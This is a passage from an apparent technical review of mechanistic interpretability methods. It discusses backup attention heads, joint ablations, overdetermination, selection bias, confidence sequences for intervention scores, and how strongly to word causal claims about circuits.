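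This ambiguity is common even in networks small enough to examine exhaustively. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) found that several subspaces could match the same algorithm with 100% IIA, and that several circuits could reproduce a network's behaviour without error.

### Joint ablations that only do more damage

A joint ablation can exceed the sum of the separate effects simply because it breaks more of the model. To check for this, Gong and colleagues removed the three name movers from the IOI circuit together with eight further heads, chosen in different ways. They compared each result with removing the name movers and the eight known backups, and also measured the damage on unrelated text:

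| How they chose the eight heads | Distance from the known-backup result (KL) | Damage on unrelated text (KL) |
|---|---|---|
| Known backups | 0 | 0.09 |
| Growth in effect after removing the name movers | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| Size of effect after removing the name movers | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| Random | 0.47 | 0.24 |

Choosing heads by the size of their effect selected components that matter for text in general, while choosing them by how much their effect grew came much closer to the known backups. The evidence is weaker for the IOI logit difference itself, where the heads chosen by growth were 0.99 logits from the known-backup result and random heads were 1.24 logits away.

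### What the intact model cannot reveal

Some components cannot be classified without removing others first. Gong and colleagues prove this with a small construction:

logits = rest + [q + (1 − q)b] w

Here w is a contribution that favours the right answer. The primary components supply q, which is 1 while they are present and 0 after they are removed. The backup's activation, b, is normally 1 and becomes 0 when researchers ablate the backup. Another component, n, also has an activation of 1, but it has no influence because it does not appear in the formula.

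When q is 1, the bracket equals 1 whatever b is, so ablating b changes nothing and the gradient with respect to b is zero. The same is true of n. Any score based only on each component's activation, gradient and separate ablation effect in the intact model must rank b and n equally. When q is 0, the bracket equals b, so ablating b removes the whole contribution, while ablating n still changes nothing.

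The proof covers only those three measurements and a backup that has no effect in the intact model. Real backups tend to have some effect there, and other information, such as which words a head attends to, might distinguish the two components. Still, a zero effect alone doesn't show that a component is irrelevant, because it may be a backup that acts only after a failure the experiment never caused.

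### Overdetermination and preemption

*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) applies an example from philosophy to neural networks. In the overdetermination version, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and both rocks hit and shatter it. The bottle would still have broken if only one of them had thrown, so removing either throw alone doesn't change the outcome. In the preemption version, Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks the bottle, but Billy's would have broken it if hers had missed.

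Mueller treats backup heads as a case of preemption, which is easier to investigate because researchers can remove a known component and see which others begin to affect the output. Mueller also expects simple ablation to reveal the primary component. But if the backup compensated perfectly, ablating the primary component would not change the output, and researchers would have to find it through its direct effect.

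When an effect is overdetermined, ablating one component at a time gives no starting point, because each cause appears unimportant by itself. Denoising can still find each cause, since any one of them is enough to produce the effect, so Mueller recommends injecting activations as well as ablating them. Injection does not help with a backup that writes nothing in the clean run, because there is nothing to inject.

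Researchers can also measure the effect on an intermediate component. In Pythia-70M, a known circuit for continuing numbered lists contained a feature for the next item in a sequence, but did not show how the model computed it. Mueller repeated the search, this time measuring effects on that feature's activity, and found features earlier in the model for individual numbers, lists of numbers and increasing sequences. A component that affects such an intermediate feature can matter to the computation even if other components hide its effect on the final answer.

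In 2024, Mueller knew of no confirmed case of overdetermination in a large language model, because parallel contributions usually add up, so each one has a measurable effect. The six neurons that promote words beginning with a vowel are close to being such a case, but their contributions may still add up in the logits.

In 17 of the 28 cases where patching all 12 neurons flipped the answer, Yavuz found two subsets with no neuron in common that could each flip it. But the effects on the logit difference were roughly additive, with subsets having about 80% of the effect predicted by adding up their neurons' separate effects. The size of the original lead seems to matter more. Such pairs existed in 13 of 15 cases with a lead below 4 logits, but in only 4 of 13 with a larger lead. Yavuz chose this cut-off after seeing some of the results.

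Testing every combination would avoid missing joint causes. Yavuz could do this because 12 neurons have only 4,096 subsets. Testing all 10,296 pairs of GPT-2 small's 144 heads is manageable, but the heads also form 487,344 triples and about 2 × 10⁴³ subsets in total. The model's 36,864 MLP neurons form 679 million pairs. Vaidyanathan and colleagues point out that researchers found the IOI backups through group ablations guided by hypotheses about what the heads did. Such hypotheses are harder to form for larger models.

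### Selection and repeated checking

A suitable test can still mislead if researchers select and score components on the same prompts. If none of 144 heads had any effect, sampling error would still put the highest-scoring head about 2.6 standard errors above zero on average. Measuring the selected head on new prompts removes this bias.

Testing on new prompts also shows how far a result extends. Yavuz selected neurons using one phrasing of each question. On other phrasings, the ranking of all the subsets hardly changed, with correlations of 0.97 to 0.98. On different questions, intervening on the same neurons reduced the answer's lead by only 9% to 18%.

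Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, provides intervals for experiments that researchers monitor or adjust as they run. The method treats a score as an average over a stated population of prompts and interventions. For scores between 0 and 1, the simplest interval has a half-width of at most ε, with an error probability of δ, if the number of samples satisfies

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

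A 95% interval of ±0.05 needs 738 samples. If researchers score 144 heads and report the best, they can divide δ by 144 so that all the intervals hold simultaneously. Each head then needs 1,732 samples.

This interval is valid only if the researchers fix n in advance. If they keep checking and stop when the result looks good, they have many chances to be misled. A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one for each sample size. The probability that all of them contain the true value is at least 95%, so researchers can stop whenever they like. One construction divides the 5% error probability among the sample sizes in proportion to 1/n². At 2,000 samples, its interval is ±0.070, compared with ±0.030 when the sample size is fixed in advance.

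An interval based on betting is often much narrower. A hypothetical gambler starts with 1 unit and bets against a proposed average. If that average is right, the bets have no expected profit, and the gambler's capital has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 units. The 95% interval contains every proposed average for which the capital has stayed below 20 units. When scores vary little, the method quickly excludes wrong averages.

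On a 13-head version of the IOI circuit, patching restored an average of 97.2% of the effect. The betting method needed 102 samples to establish that the true average was at least 90%, while the simpler sequence needed 1,875.

Researchers may also want to sample suspected failures more often. Suppose one kind of prompt makes up 10% of the population, and they reserve 30% of their draws for it while drawing the rest from the whole population. That kind then makes up 37% of the sample. Counting each of its results 0.27 times and every other result 1.43 times restores the original proportions. Oversampling can uncover failures sooner, but in one of Asiaee's image-classification tests it doubled the number of samples needed to confirm a high score.

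The guarantee applies only to the score that the researchers define. Asiaee limits scores to between 0 and 1, which can create a partial effect. If a patch scores 50% on half of the prompts and 150% on the other half, the average is 100%, but capping the scores lowers it to 75%. The result also depends on the population tested. One compressed image classifier matched the original in 99% of tests when each internal value had a 10% chance of being swapped, but in only 69% when the chance was 50%.

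### Wording a claim

A narrow interval around an effect does not show which mechanism produced the effect. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, examined ten papers and found that none had a section on the assumptions that would link its measurements to its causal claims. They ask researchers to list these assumptions, test at least one, and explain how the conclusion would change if an assumption failed. In the landmark example, one such assumption is that no later component responds to the patch.

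Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, compared the wording of 186 claims from 50 papers with the evidence for them. About half could be read as stronger than the evidence, often because of words such as "encodes" or "the circuit". Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that some of this wording may just be convention.

They also argue that ordinary patching cannot establish that a component is necessary, because necessity depends on what stays fixed. If B is a backup, the patch lowers the lead by 2 when B can respond and by 4 when B is frozen. Both results are correct, so researchers have to specify whether B was frozen when they report how much the direction matters.

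The table suggests wordings for the landmark example at three levels of evidence, supposing that the tests point to a parallel route.

| Evidence | Reasonable claim | Too strong |
|---|---|---|
| Weak: one patch, scored on the prompts used to choose the direction | "On these prompts, patching direction d lowered the lead of 'Paris' by 2 logits, half of the total effect." | "Direction d encodes the landmark." |
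| Medium: the same effect on new prompts and in denoising, a Big Ben control, and a whole-state effect of 2 | "On new prompts of this form, d transfers landmark information and accounts for the effect available at this site. The rest of the total effect depends on something outside the site." | "The model identifies landmarks using d." |
| Strong: in addition, B has an effect of 2 alone and 4 together with d, freezing B changes nothing, and matched random heads do not reproduce the result | "On prompts of this form, d and head B carry landmark information by parallel routes. Each contributes about 2 logits, and together they reproduce the total effect." | "Direction d and head B are the model's landmark circuit." |
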